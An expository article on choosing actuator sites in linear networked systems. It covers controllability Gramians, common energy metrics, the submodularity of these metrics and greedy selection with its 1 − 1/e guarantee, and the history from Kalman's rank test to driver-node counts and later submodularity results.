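# Where to place actuators: greedy selection and the submodularity of controllability Gramian metrics

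## The placement problem and the mathematics behind it

Actuator placement is the problem of choosing where to apply inputs to a system when only a few can be used. An actuator is a point where an input can enter, such as a generator whose output an operator can vary or a protein that a drug can act on. Large networks have far more of these points than anyone can use. The choice matters because an input at one node reaches the others only through the network's connections. The controllability Gramian is a matrix that summarizes how much effort it takes to steer the system with a given set of actuators. Much of the theory of placement involves reducing this matrix to a single number and determining how hard that number is to optimize.

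Most applications are to engineered and biological networks, though the mathematics requires only a linear model. Sato (2026), in *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design*, considers brain and social networks, where an intervention may be a policy or an allocation of resources rather than a physical device.

### The linear model

The standard model is the differential equation

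dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

The state x is a list of n numbers, one for each node. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, give as examples the voltages in a power grid, the concentrations of chemicals in a genetic network and people's opinions in a social network. The matrix A describes the network's own dynamics, with the entry in row i and column j giving how strongly node j affects node i. The input u is a list of time-varying signals set from outside the network, and each column of B describes how one actuator's signal enters the nodes. The system is stable if its state decays to zero when the inputs are zero.

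A column of B with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere acts on one node. Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, distinguishes this case from the more general one, in which an actuator at one site acts directly on several variables, as a direct-current power link does at its two ends. A column of B can represent either kind of site.

Although they acknowledge that real networks are nonlinear, Cortesi, Summers and Lygeros (2014) start from a linear model in *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics*. They do so partly because a linear model approximates a nonlinear one near an equilibrium, and partly because nobody at the time understood the combinatorics of placement even in the linear case.

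Now suppose there are M candidate columns b₁, …, b_M, of which the designer can choose k. Each set S of k candidates gives an input matrix B_S, and the task is to find the S with the best value of some score f(S). Choosing 10 candidates from 100 gives about 17 trillion sets, too many to try them all. In the reverse problem, the designer fixes the required performance and looks for the fewest actuators that achieve it. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) surveys both problems.

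### What it costs to reach a state

The control energy of an input u is its squared magnitude integrated over time, ∫|u(t)|² dt from 0 to T, where the horizon T is the time allowed. The name "energy" is a convention, and whether the quantity is proportional to physical energy depends on what u represents.

Start the system at rest, with x = 0. An input at time t enters through B, and the network then carries it along for the remaining T − t units of time. The matrix exponential exp(A(T−t)) describes that carrying, so the final state is

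x(T) = ∫ exp(A(T−t)) B u(t) dt.

Many different inputs arrive at the same final state. The price of the cheapest depends on the controllability Gramian,

W(T) = ∫ exp(At) B B' exp(A't) dt,

where both integrals run from 0 to T and a prime marks the transpose of a matrix or vector. W(T) is a symmetric n-by-n matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If it has an inverse, the least energy that takes the system from rest to x is x'W(T)⁻¹x.

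*Twofold Control* (Lazar and Vlašić, 2026) proves the minimum-energy formula for a wider problem, in which the designer also picks the starting state, and the same argument works for a start fixed at zero. Let p = W⁻¹x. The input u*(t) = B' exp(A'(T−t)) p gives x(T) = Wp = x, so it reaches the target. Any other input that reaches x has the form u* + h, where h on its own would leave the system at zero at time T. The inner product of u* and h is p' times the state that h produces at time T, which is zero. So u* and h are orthogonal, and by Pythagoras the energy of u* + h is the energy of u* plus the energy of h. Therefore no input that reaches x uses less energy than u*, whose energy is p'Wp = x'W⁻¹x.

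The minimum energy needed to move the system one unit along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ is 1/λ. If λ is zero, no input can move the system in that direction, and the energy is infinite by convention. The states reachable with at most one unit of energy fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes lie along the eigenvectors and have lengths √λ.

More time never makes a destination dearer. Lall, in *Controllability and state transfer*, derives this from the fact that W(T) can only grow as T does, so that its inverse can only shrink. For a stable system W(T) settles down to a finite limit, the infinite-horizon Gramian W, and there is no need to compute the integral, because W solves the Lyapunov equation

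AW + WA' + BB' = 0.

The Lyapunov equation AW + WA' = −BB' follows from differentiating exp(At)BB'exp(A't) with respect to t, which gives A times the expression plus the expression times A'. Integrating this derivative from zero to infinity gives AW + WA'. The integral also equals −BB', because the expression starts at BB' and decays to zero. The equation is linear in the entries of W, and specialised solvers handle it for large networks.

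For an unstable system, the infinite-horizon Gramian integral can diverge, and some states may then take almost no input energy to reach. According to Stanford University's lecture notes *Controllability and state transfer* (2003), the input gives the state a small kick and the instability carries it the rest of the way, which is the basis of highly manoeuvrable, unstable aircraft. The finite-horizon Gramian can still be used for these systems.

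### The Gramian of a set is a sum

The subject rests on one piece of algebra. Multiply out B_S B_S' and the product is the sum of b_i b_i' over the members of S, with one term for each actuator and no cross terms. Put that sum inside the integral and split the integral up:

W_S = sum of W_i over all i in S,

where W_i is the Gramian of actuator i acting alone. *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) uses the identity to pick actuators, and Summers and colleagues build their later proofs on it.

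With M candidate actuators, we can therefore solve M Lyapunov equations once and get the Gramian of any set by addition. Since each W_i has no negative eigenvalues, adding an actuator never increases the energy needed to reach a state. But the energies themselves don't add, because energy depends on the inverse of W, and the inverse of a sum is not the sum of the inverses. Placement is difficult because two actuators may largely duplicate each other, or each may make the other more useful.

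### Two nodes worked through

Take two nodes that each decay at rate 1, with node 1 feeding node 2. Writing matrices row by row,

A = [[−1, 0], [1, −1]].

A unit impulse at node 1 leaves the state at exp(−t)·(1, t) after t units of time: node 1 responds at once and node 2 with a lag. An impulse at node 2 gives exp(−t)·(0, 1), since nothing flows back. Integrating the products of these entries over an infinite horizon gives

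W₁ = [[1/2, 1/4], [1/4, 1/4]] and W₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 1/2]].

Suppose we want to move only node 2 by one unit, to x = (0, 1). With the actuator at node 1, the inverse Gramian is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]] and the minimum input energy is 8. This is high because the controller has to drive node 1 up to feed node 2, then use more energy to bring node 1 back to zero. With s units of time left, the optimal input is exp(−s)·(8s − 4), which is positive until half a time unit before the end and negative after that. Shortening the horizon to one time unit raises the minimum energy to about 33.5.

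With both inputs, W = W₁ + W₂ = [[1/2, 1/4], [1/4, 3/4]], its inverse is [[2.4, −0.8], [−0.8, 1.6]], and the energy required drops from 8 with node 1 alone to 1.6. Node 2's input alone requires 2, so adding node 1 to node 2 saves little energy for this destination.

The result is different for the opposite target state, x = (1, 0). An actuator at node 1 alone can reach it with energy 4, while an actuator at node 2 alone cannot reach it at all. Together they reach it with energy 2.4. The actuator at node 2 has no influence on node 1, but it reduces the energy needed to move node 1 by 40 percent because it cancels the effect that spills over into node 2.

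The better site also depends on which variables matter. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, uses a matrix C to select the target variables and replaces W with CWC'. If only node 2 matters, CWC' is 1/4 for an input at node 1 and 1/2 for an input at node 2, so moving node 2 by one unit takes 4 units of energy from node 1 but only 2 from node 2. With one actuator, node 2 is therefore the better site for this target, although node 1 is the only choice if every state must be reachable.

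### Five ways to score a Gramian

To compare sets of actuators, we need to reduce the controllability Gramian W, which is a matrix, to a single number. Five scores are common, and each is a simple function of the eigenvalues of W. The last three columns of the table give their values in the two-node example.

| Metric | From the eigenvalues | What it rewards | Node 1 | Node 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
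| Trace, tr(W) | their sum | a large total response to impulses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Log determinant, log det W | sum of their logarithms | a large volume of reachable states | −2.77 | −∞ | −1.16 |
| Average energy, tr(W⁻¹) (lower is better) | sum of their reciprocals | cheap travel to a random state | 12 | ∞ | 4 |
| Worst case, λmin(W) | the smallest | cheap travel in the hardest direction | 0.095 | 0 | 0.345 |
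| Rank, rank(W) | number that are not zero | more directions reachable at any cost | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The trace is the easiest metric to compute, but it is also easy to misread. A unit impulse at actuator i sends the state along exp(At)b_i, and the squared size of that response, integrated over time, is exactly tr(W_i). A large trace therefore means that the system reacts strongly to its inputs, but not that they can steer it to a desired state. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, relate the trace to average energy through the inequality tr(W⁻¹)/n ≥ n/tr(W). This bounds the average energy only from below, so the average can be very high even when the trace is large. They also warn that maximising the trace need not make the system controllable. For example, suppose two unconnected nodes decay at rate 1/2, so that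 each W_i is just b_i b_i', and the candidate columns are (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their traces are 9, 4 and 1. With a budget of two, the trace metric puts both actuators on the first node, so no input can affect the second.

The log determinant is related to the volume of the reachable ellipsoid, which is proportional to the product of its half-axes √λ, and so to the square root of det W. Summers and colleagues incorrectly give the nth root in a widely used preprint. The two roots agree only when n = 2, so the example above does not reveal the error, but a three-dimensional one does. If W is four times the identity, the reachable set is a ball of radius 2, with eight times the volume of the unit ball; the square root of det W is 8 and the cube root is 4. Cortesi and colleagues also give the nth root, as does *Optimal Input Placement in Lattice Graphs* (2018), which adds a rule that multiplying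 W by c multiplies the volume by c. That rule follows from the wrong formula, and the correct factor is c to the power n/2. The error does not change the ranking of actuator sets, since both roots increase with the determinant, but it does change comparisons of how much bigger one reachable set is than another. Sato and Lazar and Vlašić both state the square root correctly.

The average energy is the average of x'W⁻¹x over targets x drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The average of xx' over the sphere is the identity matrix divided by n, so the average energy is tr(W⁻¹)/n. In the example, it is 6 with an actuator at node 1 alone and 2 with actuators at both nodes. A single unreachable direction makes the average infinite, however little energy the others require.

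The worst-case metric depends only on the direction that takes the most energy, where a unit move requires 1/λmin: about 10.5 from node 1 and 2.9 from both. This energy can be enormous even when the Gramian has full rank. Pasqualetti and colleagues give the example of a chain of n nodes in discrete time, where each node passes half its value to the next at every step and the only input is at the head. The rank is n, so every state is reachable. But the smallest eigenvalue is 2 to the power −(2n − 2), however long the time horizon, so the hardest unit move takes 4 to the power n − 1 in energy. For ten nodes that is 262,144, and for twenty it is more than 270 billion.

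The choice of metric depends partly on how units affect the ranking of actuator sets. Changing the units of the state shifts log det W by the same constant for every set, so the ranking stays the same. A ranking by average energy can change. Sato shows this with two unconnected nodes that share a fixed amount of actuation. Minimising average energy initially splits the actuation equally, but making the unit of node 1 three times as large gives that node three quarters of it, even though the system is the same. When nodes measure different kinds of things, such as prices and head counts, an average-energy ranking therefore partly reflects the choice of units. A log-determinant ranking avoids this, but it treats a given percentage gain as equally valuable in every direction.

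### Set functions, diminishing returns and greedy selection

Once somebody has settled on a metric, each set of actuators has a score. A rule of this kind, which gives a number f(S) to every subset S of the candidates, is a set function. The marginal gain of an actuator a, given a set S that does not contain it, is

Δ(a | S) = f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S).

The function f is submodular if marginal gains never grow as the set grows: Δ(a | S) ≥ Δ(a | T) whenever T contains S and a is outside T. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, illustrate this with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new disc adds only the ground that no earlier disc covers, so it cannot add more after other sensors have been placed. They also give an equivalent definition without marginal gains, f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) for every pair of sets.

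If the inequalities are reversed, f is supermodular. If f is both submodular and supermodular, it is modular, and each actuator contributes a fixed amount whatever other actuators are present. Lower average energy is better, so authors either maximise −tr(W⁻¹) and ask whether it is submodular or, equivalently, minimise tr(W⁻¹) and ask whether it is supermodular.

In the two-node example, adding node 2 raises the trace by 0.5 whether or not node 1 is already in use. It raises the rank by 1 when there is no other actuator and by 0 when node 1 is present. It adds nothing to the worst-case metric on its own, because the system remains uncontrollable, but adds 0.25 when node 1 is present. A single case where the gain grows with another actuator present is enough to show that the worst-case metric is not submodular.

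The log determinant and the average energy are infinite for any set of actuators that does not make W invertible, including the empty set. Summers and colleagues avoid this by assuming baseline actuators that make the system controllable before selection begins. Dutta and colleagues instead use ½ log det(I + W), which is finite for every set. In the example, node 2 adds 0.203 to this score when chosen first and 0.173 when chosen after node 1.

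Greedy selection builds a set one actuator at a time. It starts with S₀ empty, computes Δ(a | S_i) for every candidate a outside S_i, adds the candidate with the largest gain to form S_{i+1}, and stops after k steps. With 100 candidates and a budget of ten, it evaluates 955 sets, while exhaustive search would evaluate 17 trillion. Each evaluation also takes little computation, because the Gramian of the enlarged set is the current one plus a single W_a computed in advance. If f is modular, the greedy set is optimal, and sorting the candidates by their individual scores finds it. If f is submodular and adding an actuator never decreases it, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible improvement over the starting set.

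## 1960 to 2013: from a yes-or-no test to a search over input sites

Control theorists knew how to check whether a given set of actuators could steer a linear system long before they had a good way to choose the set. A system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. In the early 1960s, Rudolf Kalman showed that this can be checked by computing the rank of a single matrix.

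### Kalman's and Lin's tests

For a system with n nodes, Kalman's test places n matrices side by side,

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B],

and the system is controllable exactly when the result has rank n. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control principles of complex systems*, derive the condition from the formula for the final state x(T). The matrix exponential in that formula is a power series in A, so every reachable state is a combination of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. The powers from Aⁿ upwards add no new directions, because each of them is a combination of lower powers. If the columns span fewer than n dimensions, the system can't leave the subspace that they do span, however large the input.

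In the two-node example, an actuator at node 1 gives the columns (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which have rank 2. An actuator at node 2 gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have rank 1. The Gramians for the two placements also have ranks 2 and 1, because the Gramian always has the same rank as the controllability matrix.

A star network shows how control can fail even when the input reaches every node. In this example, a hub, node 1, feeds nodes 2 and 3 with strengths a₂₁ and a₃₁, and there are no other links. With an actuator at the hub, the three columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0, a₂₁, a₃₁) and (0, 0, 0), so the rank is 2. Any signal at the hub moves the outer nodes in the same fixed proportion, so it cannot control them independently.

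Kalman's test requires every entry of A, which nobody has measured for most large networks. The entries of A^(n−1) can also be enormous or tiny, and rounding errors then corrupt the computed rank. In 1974 Ching-Tai Lin avoided both problems by considering only which entries of A are zero. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of values for its nonzero entries makes it controllable. Almost every other choice then makes it controllable too, because the rank can drop only where certain polynomials in the entries equal zero.

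Lin also showed how to determine this from the network diagram. A network fails the test if some node can't be reached from any input, or if the network contains a dilation, which is a group of nodes with fewer direct sources of influence than members. The star's two outer nodes form a dilation because they share one source.

The exceptions to "almost every" can be ordinary networks. Adding links in both directions between the outer nodes of the star makes it structurally controllable from the hub. Liu and Barabási note that control still fails if a₃₂a₂₁² = a₂₃a₃₁², which holds whenever all four links have the same strength. Lin's theorem assumes that link strengths are independent, which they aren't in a symmetric or unweighted network.

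Both tests take the actuators as given. Engineers developed many criteria for placing them, which Marc van de Wal and Bram de Jager surveyed in 2001. Summers and colleagues cite that survey for the variety of metrics and for the belief that choosing actuators by a Gramian metric was a difficult combinatorial problem. A designer could try every set of actuators for a small system, but had no method with a guarantee for a large one.

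### Counting driver nodes

Interest revived when network scientists asked how few independent signals a network needs to be controllable. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) defined driver nodes as the nodes that must each receive their own signal. Finding the smallest set of driver nodes by brute force would take 2^N − 1 rank tests for N nodes. Liu and colleagues proved that maximum matching, a standard problem in graph theory, gives the answer much faster.

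A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. In the largest matching, each node at the end of a link can take its signal from the node at the start of that link. Every other node needs its own input signal, so if the largest matching has m links, the number of drivers is N − m, or 1 if the matching covers every node. A chain needs one driver, at its head. A star with one hub and N − 1 outer nodes needs N − 1 drivers, because the hub can pass its signal to only one outer node. Finding the largest matching takes at most about √N × L steps for a network with L links, which is practical for hundreds of thousands of nodes.

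The driver count is the smallest number of columns that B can have when the designer may fill them in freely, connecting one signal to as many nodes as necessary. In actuator placement the columns come from a fixed list, so the driver count doesn't solve that problem, even when controllability is the only goal.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. They also rewired each network at random in two ways. One kept every node's number of incoming and outgoing links, and the other kept only the totals for the whole network. Selected results show the share of nodes that must be drivers.

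| Network | Nodes | Links | Real network | Rewired, link counts kept | Rewired fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 12,873 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 8.3% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 32.5% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 2,345 | 16.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Slashdot users | 82,168 | 948,464 | 4.5% | 27.8% | 0.002% |
| Manufacturing company, internal | 77 | 2,228 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

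Sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links need the most drivers. In a random network where nodes have ⟨k⟩ links on average, the share of drivers falls roughly as exp(−⟨k⟩/2) once ⟨k⟩ is large, so it is below 1 percent at ten links per node. Unevenness raises the share, because a hub leaves most of the nodes it points to unmatched. Drivers tend not to be hubs.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the number of drivers depends mainly on how many links each node has, not on where those links lead. Their driver counts span six orders of magnitude, and on that scale the rewired networks match the real ones well, but individual networks can still be far off. Rewiring the network of Slashdot, a technology news site, multiplies its driver count by six even though every user keeps the same number of links.

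### Two objections to the count

The four gene networks in the study needed between 75 and 97 percent of their nodes as drivers, which biologists found hard to reconcile with laboratory experience. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, pointed out that experimenters had turned one type of cell into another by overexpressing one to five of about 30,000 genes. They suggested that genes are so coordinated that a cell can occupy only a small part of its theoretical state space. Five to fifteen patterns of gene activity were enough to describe most observable cell types.

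Liu, Slotine and Barabási replied to Müller and Schuppert that reprogramming a cell is much easier than full control. Reprogramming means moving the cell from one stable state to another, while full control means being able to reach every combination of gene activities. If a single gene regulates many others and their relative levels don't matter, an input at that gene is enough.

They also blamed incomplete maps. They calculated that if researchers found ten times as many regulatory links, the share of drivers would fall from 80 percent to about 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. That figure is rough because it extrapolates from formulas for densely connected networks to maps that are sparse and very uneven.

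Later work supported Müller and Schuppert on the practical question. *Is genetic reprogramming a game of "Guess Who?"* (ASU News, 2021) reports that researchers calculated how many components of a cell model a controller would have to force to guarantee a particular final state, and a few were enough in all 49 models. The diagram alone does not reliably identify which components to force. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2016) tested methods based only on structure against models of fruit fly development, the yeast cell cycle and flower formation, and found that the methods sometimes called for too many control variables and sometimes too few.

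The second objection concerned what a node does when left alone. In *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the network data almost always put zeros on the diagonal of A. A node with a zero there holds its value forever unless a neighbour or an input changes it. Real nodes rarely do this, since molecules degrade, animals die and neurons return to their resting state. A network with an all-zero diagonal also can't be stable, because the eigenvalues of A then sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

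If each node has its own decay rate, one driver is enough for any network. This is because a decay rate is a link in the diagram from a node to itself, and together these self-links form a matching that covers every node.

Cowan and colleagues also proved this directly. If one signal is connected to every node, all links between nodes are set to zero and the nodes have different decay rates, the system is controllable. By Lin's theorem, almost every choice of link strengths and decay rates is then controllable too. They considered this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and took it as a reason to doubt the use of structural controllability here. They conceded, however, that zeros on the diagonal may be reasonable when control acts much faster than the nodes decay.

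Liu and Barabási replied that decay rates need not be independent of one another. If every node decays at the same rate, the rank of Kalman's matrix is the same as with no decay, and the original driver count still holds. So the minimum number of signals can be one or thousands, depending on whether the decay rates are exactly equal.

### From counts to energy

Measuring energy removes this sudden jump. Take two unconnected nodes that receive the same signal, with decay rates of 1 and 1.01. The system passes Kalman's test for controllability. Moving both nodes up by one unit, to (1, 1), takes an energy of about 4, but moving one up and the other down, to (1, −1), takes about 325,000, because the signal can separate the nodes only through the small difference in their decay rates. With rates of 1 and 2, the energy for (1, −1) falls to 102, and with equal rates it is infinite. A system with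 nearly equal rates is therefore uncontrollable for practical purposes.

Cowan and colleagues also argued that, since almost every system is formally controllable, engineers should ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, and they recommended tests based on the Gramian. By then other researchers were measuring how control energy grows with network size. In their summary of these results, Liu and Barabási report that in networks with a few large hubs, the energy for the hardest direction grows more slowly than the number of nodes N if every node has an input, but exponentially in N if only one does. With N_D drivers, it grows roughly as exp(N/N_D). They also describe work by Jie Sun and Adilson Motter, who found in 2013 that below a certain number of inputs, numerical attempts to compute the control signal always fail, even in systems that pass the rank test comfortably.

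Pasqualetti and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2013. They proved that, for a stable, symmetric network of n nodes in discrete time, λmin(W) is at most μ^(2(⌈n/k⌉ − 1))/(1 − μ²), where k is the number of nodes with inputs, μ is the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 nodes and μ = 0.9, a single input node needs an energy of at least 218 million for the hardest unit move, wherever the node is placed. With ten input nodes, the bound falls to about 1.3, though the true energy may be higher. To keep the worst-case energy below a fixed limit, the number of input nodes must grow in proportion to the network, whereas one node can be enough for formal controllability. They still regarded choosing the best nodes by a Gramian metric as a hard combinatorial problem in most cases, for which the only methods were heuristics without guarantees and optimisation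 procedures that didn't scale.

Maximum matching finds a smallest set of driver nodes without comparing alternatives, which had made the driver-node approach attractive. But many sets of the same size can make a network controllable while requiring very different amounts of energy, so choosing a set by energy requires a search over subsets.

### The 1 − 1/e theorem

The operations researchers George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher had proved a guarantee for this kind of search in 1978. Their 1 − 1/e bound for greedy selection of k elements holds for any submodular set function f that is monotone, meaning that adding an element never lowers f.

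Dutta and colleagues give a short proof. Let O be a best set of k actuators, let S_t be the greedy set after t picks, and let g_t = f(O) − f(S_t) be the remaining gap.

1. Add all the members of O to S_t. The enlarged set contains O, so by monotonicity its value is at least f(O), and the additions together gain at least g_t.
2. Now make the additions one at a time. Each actuator joins a set that already contains S_t, so by diminishing returns it gains no more than it would by joining S_t alone. The separate gains Δ(o | S_t) of these actuators therefore add up to at least g_t.
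3. There are at most k of them, so at least one has a separate gain of g_t/k or more.
4. Greedy selection takes the actuator with the largest gain, so its next pick also gains at least g_t/k.

Each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap:

g_(t+1) ≤ (1 − 1/k) g_t.

After k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times its original size, a factor that is always below 1/e. Greedy selection therefore closes at least 75 percent of the gap when k is 2 and 65 percent when k is 10, and this guarantee approaches 63.2 percent as k grows. By the same argument, a greedy set of 2k actuators closes at least 86 percent of the gap to the best set of k.

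The percentage applies to the improvement over the baseline, not to the score. If a log-determinant metric is −10 with the baseline actuators and −2 with the best set, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least about −4.9. With better baseline actuators, the gap to the best set is smaller, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute shortfall.

A small example shows how greedy selection can miss the best choice. Suppose there are eight plots of land to cover and three possible sensors, of which we can place two. A covers the first four plots, B covers the last four, and C covers two from each half. A and B together cover everything. But each sensor covers four plots on its own, so greedy selection may pick C first. The second sensor can then add only two more plots, for a total of six out of eight, which is exactly the 75 percent that the theorem guarantees for two picks.

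Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/e, even for coverage problems like the one with the sensors. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nemhauser and Wolsey had already found the same limit in 1978 for efficient methods that can learn about f only by evaluating it on particular sets.

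These limits apply to the hardest functions in the class but not to modular ones such as the trace metric. Summers and colleagues also note that greedy selection often does much better than 63 percent in practice.

### Leader selection

Andrew Clark, Linda Bushnell and Radha Poovendran, at the University of Washington, were among the first to apply submodularity to network control. They studied networks in which each node keeps adjusting its value towards those of its neighbours, as vehicles do when they hold a formation. An operator sets the values of a few nodes, called leaders, and the other nodes follow. The choice of leaders affects how quickly the followers settle and how strongly noise on the communication links disturbs them.

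Clark's thesis, *Submodularity in Dynamics and Control of Networked Systems* (2014), shows that the error caused by noise is a supermodular function of the set of leaders. Each added leader therefore reduces the error by less as the set grows, which gives greedy selection a performance guarantee. This led to the first polynomial-time algorithms with provable bounds for choosing leaders to reduce the error.

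Clark analysed the speed of convergence using random walks. Each walk starts at a follower and moves to a random neighbour at each step until it first reaches a leader. The expected number of steps, called the hitting time, gives an upper bound on how far the followers still are from their final values. The hitting time is supermodular because, on any one walk, the time to reach the set of leaders is the smallest of the times to reach each leader. A new leader shortens this time only if the walk reaches it before all the others, and the reduction can only shrink as the set of other leaders grows. Averaging over all walks preserves this property.

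For example, suppose a walk starts at node 5 on a line of eleven nodes numbered 0 to 10. With a leader only at node 0, the expected time to reach a leader is 75 steps, and adding a second leader at node 8 cuts it by 60. If nodes 0 and 10 are already leaders, the expected time is 25 steps, and adding a leader at node 8 cuts it by only 10.

The group also connected this work to controllability in *Input Selection for Performance and Controllability of Structured Linear Descriptor Systems* (Clark, Alomair and colleagues, 2014; preliminary version 2012). They allowed some entries of the system matrices to be fixed and others free. This covers networks of averaging nodes, where the entries in each row must sum to zero, so Lin's assumption of independent strengths fails. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the smallest set of inputs that satisfies their conditions for controllability.

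Clark and colleagues defined a graph controllability index for designers willing to give up full control. The index is based on the largest part of the network that a set of inputs can control, and they proved that it is submodular. A designer can add it to a submodular performance score and apply greedy selection to the sum, and the 1 − 1/e guarantee still holds. None of these scores measured control energy, so it was still unknown whether the Gramian metrics also had diminishing returns.

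## 2013 to 2014: which Gramian metrics have diminishing returns

In 2013 and 2014, Tyler Summers, Fabrizio Cortesi and John Lygeros, control engineers at ETH Zurich, worked out whether most of the common metrics have diminishing returns. Summers and Lygeros first showed that the trace is modular. With Cortesi, they then proved that the log determinant and the rank are submodular, and found a counterexample showing that the worst-case metric is not. *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017) and the 2026 survey by Dutta and colleagues both repeat the results for the log determinant and the rank. The three also published a proof that average energy has diminishing returns, but it was wrong, and they later gave a counterexample in *Correction to "On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks"*.

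### The trace: sorting finds the best set

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so the trace of a sum of matrices is the sum of their traces. Since the Gramian of a set is the sum of its members' Gramians,

tr(W_S) = sum of tr(W_i) over all i in S.

The trace is therefore modular, and the k candidates with the largest tr(W_i) form the best set, because swapping one of them for a lower-ranked candidate never raises the sum. The same argument applies to a weighted trace, tr(CWC'), where the rows of C select the outcomes that matter.

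Engineers already used the square root of tr(CWC'), called the H₂ norm, to measure how strongly a system amplifies its inputs. Nazerian, Asllani and colleagues (2025), in *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems*, split the square of this norm into one contribution for each pair of input and output nodes, so sorting these contributions also finds the best outputs for given inputs. They apply the norm to disturbances as well as control signals. They argue that power grids seem designed to keep amplification low, because a grid must hold differences in voltage phase steady. A site with a large trace may therefore be where a disturbance would do the most damage, as well as where a controller gets a large response.

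The 2013 paper that proved the result, *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks*, states that maximising the trace "effectively minimizes" average energy. The earlier case of two unconnected nodes contradicts this. So does the connected two-node example with a single actuator, if the actuator at node 2 is made twice as strong, so that its column is (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). Its Gramian then has 0 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives a trace of 2, compared with 0.75 for the actuator at node 1. With a budget of one, maximising the trace means choosing node 2. No input there can move node 1, so the average energy is infinite, compared with 6 for the actuator at node 1.

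The trace is easy to optimise because each actuator's contribution is independent of the others. For the same reason, it can't reflect whether a new actuator makes a new direction controllable or acts on one that is already controllable.

### The log determinant: a path between two Gramians

To prove that the log determinant is submodular, we need a way to say that one matrix is larger than another. Write P ≼ Q if Q − P has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently, if x'Px ≤ x'Qx for every vector x. Some pairs, such as diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), are not comparable. But if T contains S, then W_S ≼ W_T, because the difference is the sum of the extra actuators' Gramians.

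The proof uses two facts about this order. The first is that inversion reverses it, meaning that if P ≼ Q and both have only positive eigenvalues, then Q⁻¹ ≼ P⁻¹. This holds because x'P⁻¹x is the maximum of 2x'y − y'Py over all vectors y. Replacing P by Q can't raise this expression for any y, so it can't raise the maximum.

The other fact is that tr(ND) ≤ 0 if N is symmetric with no positive eigenvalues and D is symmetric with no negative ones. We can write D as a sum of terms dd', and each contributes tr(Ndd') = d'Nd, which is never positive.

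Summers and colleagues then argue as follows, assuming baseline actuators that make every Gramian invertible.

1. Let T contain S, and let a be an actuator outside T. We want to show that a adds no more to T than to S.
2. Draw a straight path from the smaller Gramian to the larger one, W(γ) = W_S + γ(W_T − W_S), with γ running from 0 to 1. The points in between need not be the Gramians of any actual set.
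3. Let g(γ) = log det(W(γ) + W_a) − log det W(γ). This is the marginal gain of a at each point on the path, so g(0) = Δ(a | S) and g(1) = Δ(a | T).
4. For a small number ε, log det(X + εD) − log det X = log det(I + εX⁻¹D), which is approximately ε tr(X⁻¹D). The derivative of g is therefore
   g'(γ) = tr[((W(γ) + W_a)⁻¹ − W(γ)⁻¹)(W_T − W_S)].
5. Since W(γ) ≼ W(γ) + W_a, inversion reverses the order and the first factor has no positive eigenvalues. The second factor has no negative ones, so g'(γ) ≤ 0.
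6. The gain therefore never rises along the path, and Δ(a | T) ≤ Δ(a | S).

Adding W_a can't lower any eigenvalue of W, so the log determinant is also monotone, and the 1 − 1/e guarantee for greedy selection therefore applies.

The result is easier to picture when W_a has rank one, so that W_a = ww' for some vector w. The marginal gain is then

Δ(a | S) = log(1 + w'W_S⁻¹w),

where w'W_S⁻¹w is the energy that the existing actuators need to reach w. A new actuator is worth most when it pushes in a direction that is expensive for the others. Adding more actuators makes that direction cheaper, so the gain falls.

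In the two-node example, the actuator at node 2 has w = (0, √½). With only node 1 in use, moving node 2 by one unit takes energy 8 and reaching w takes 4, so adding the actuator raises the log determinant by log 5, or 1.61. Once it is in place, the unit move takes only 1.6 and reaching w takes 0.8, so a second, identical actuator at node 2 adds log 1.8, or 0.59. The trace rises by 0.5 each time.

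The guarantee applies to the logarithm of the volume of reachable states, not to the volume itself. In the earlier example, the baseline scores −10 and the best set −2, so greedy selection is guaranteed to score at least about −4.9. Volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so a shortfall of 2.9 in the log determinant means the greedy set's volume could be as little as 23 percent of the best.

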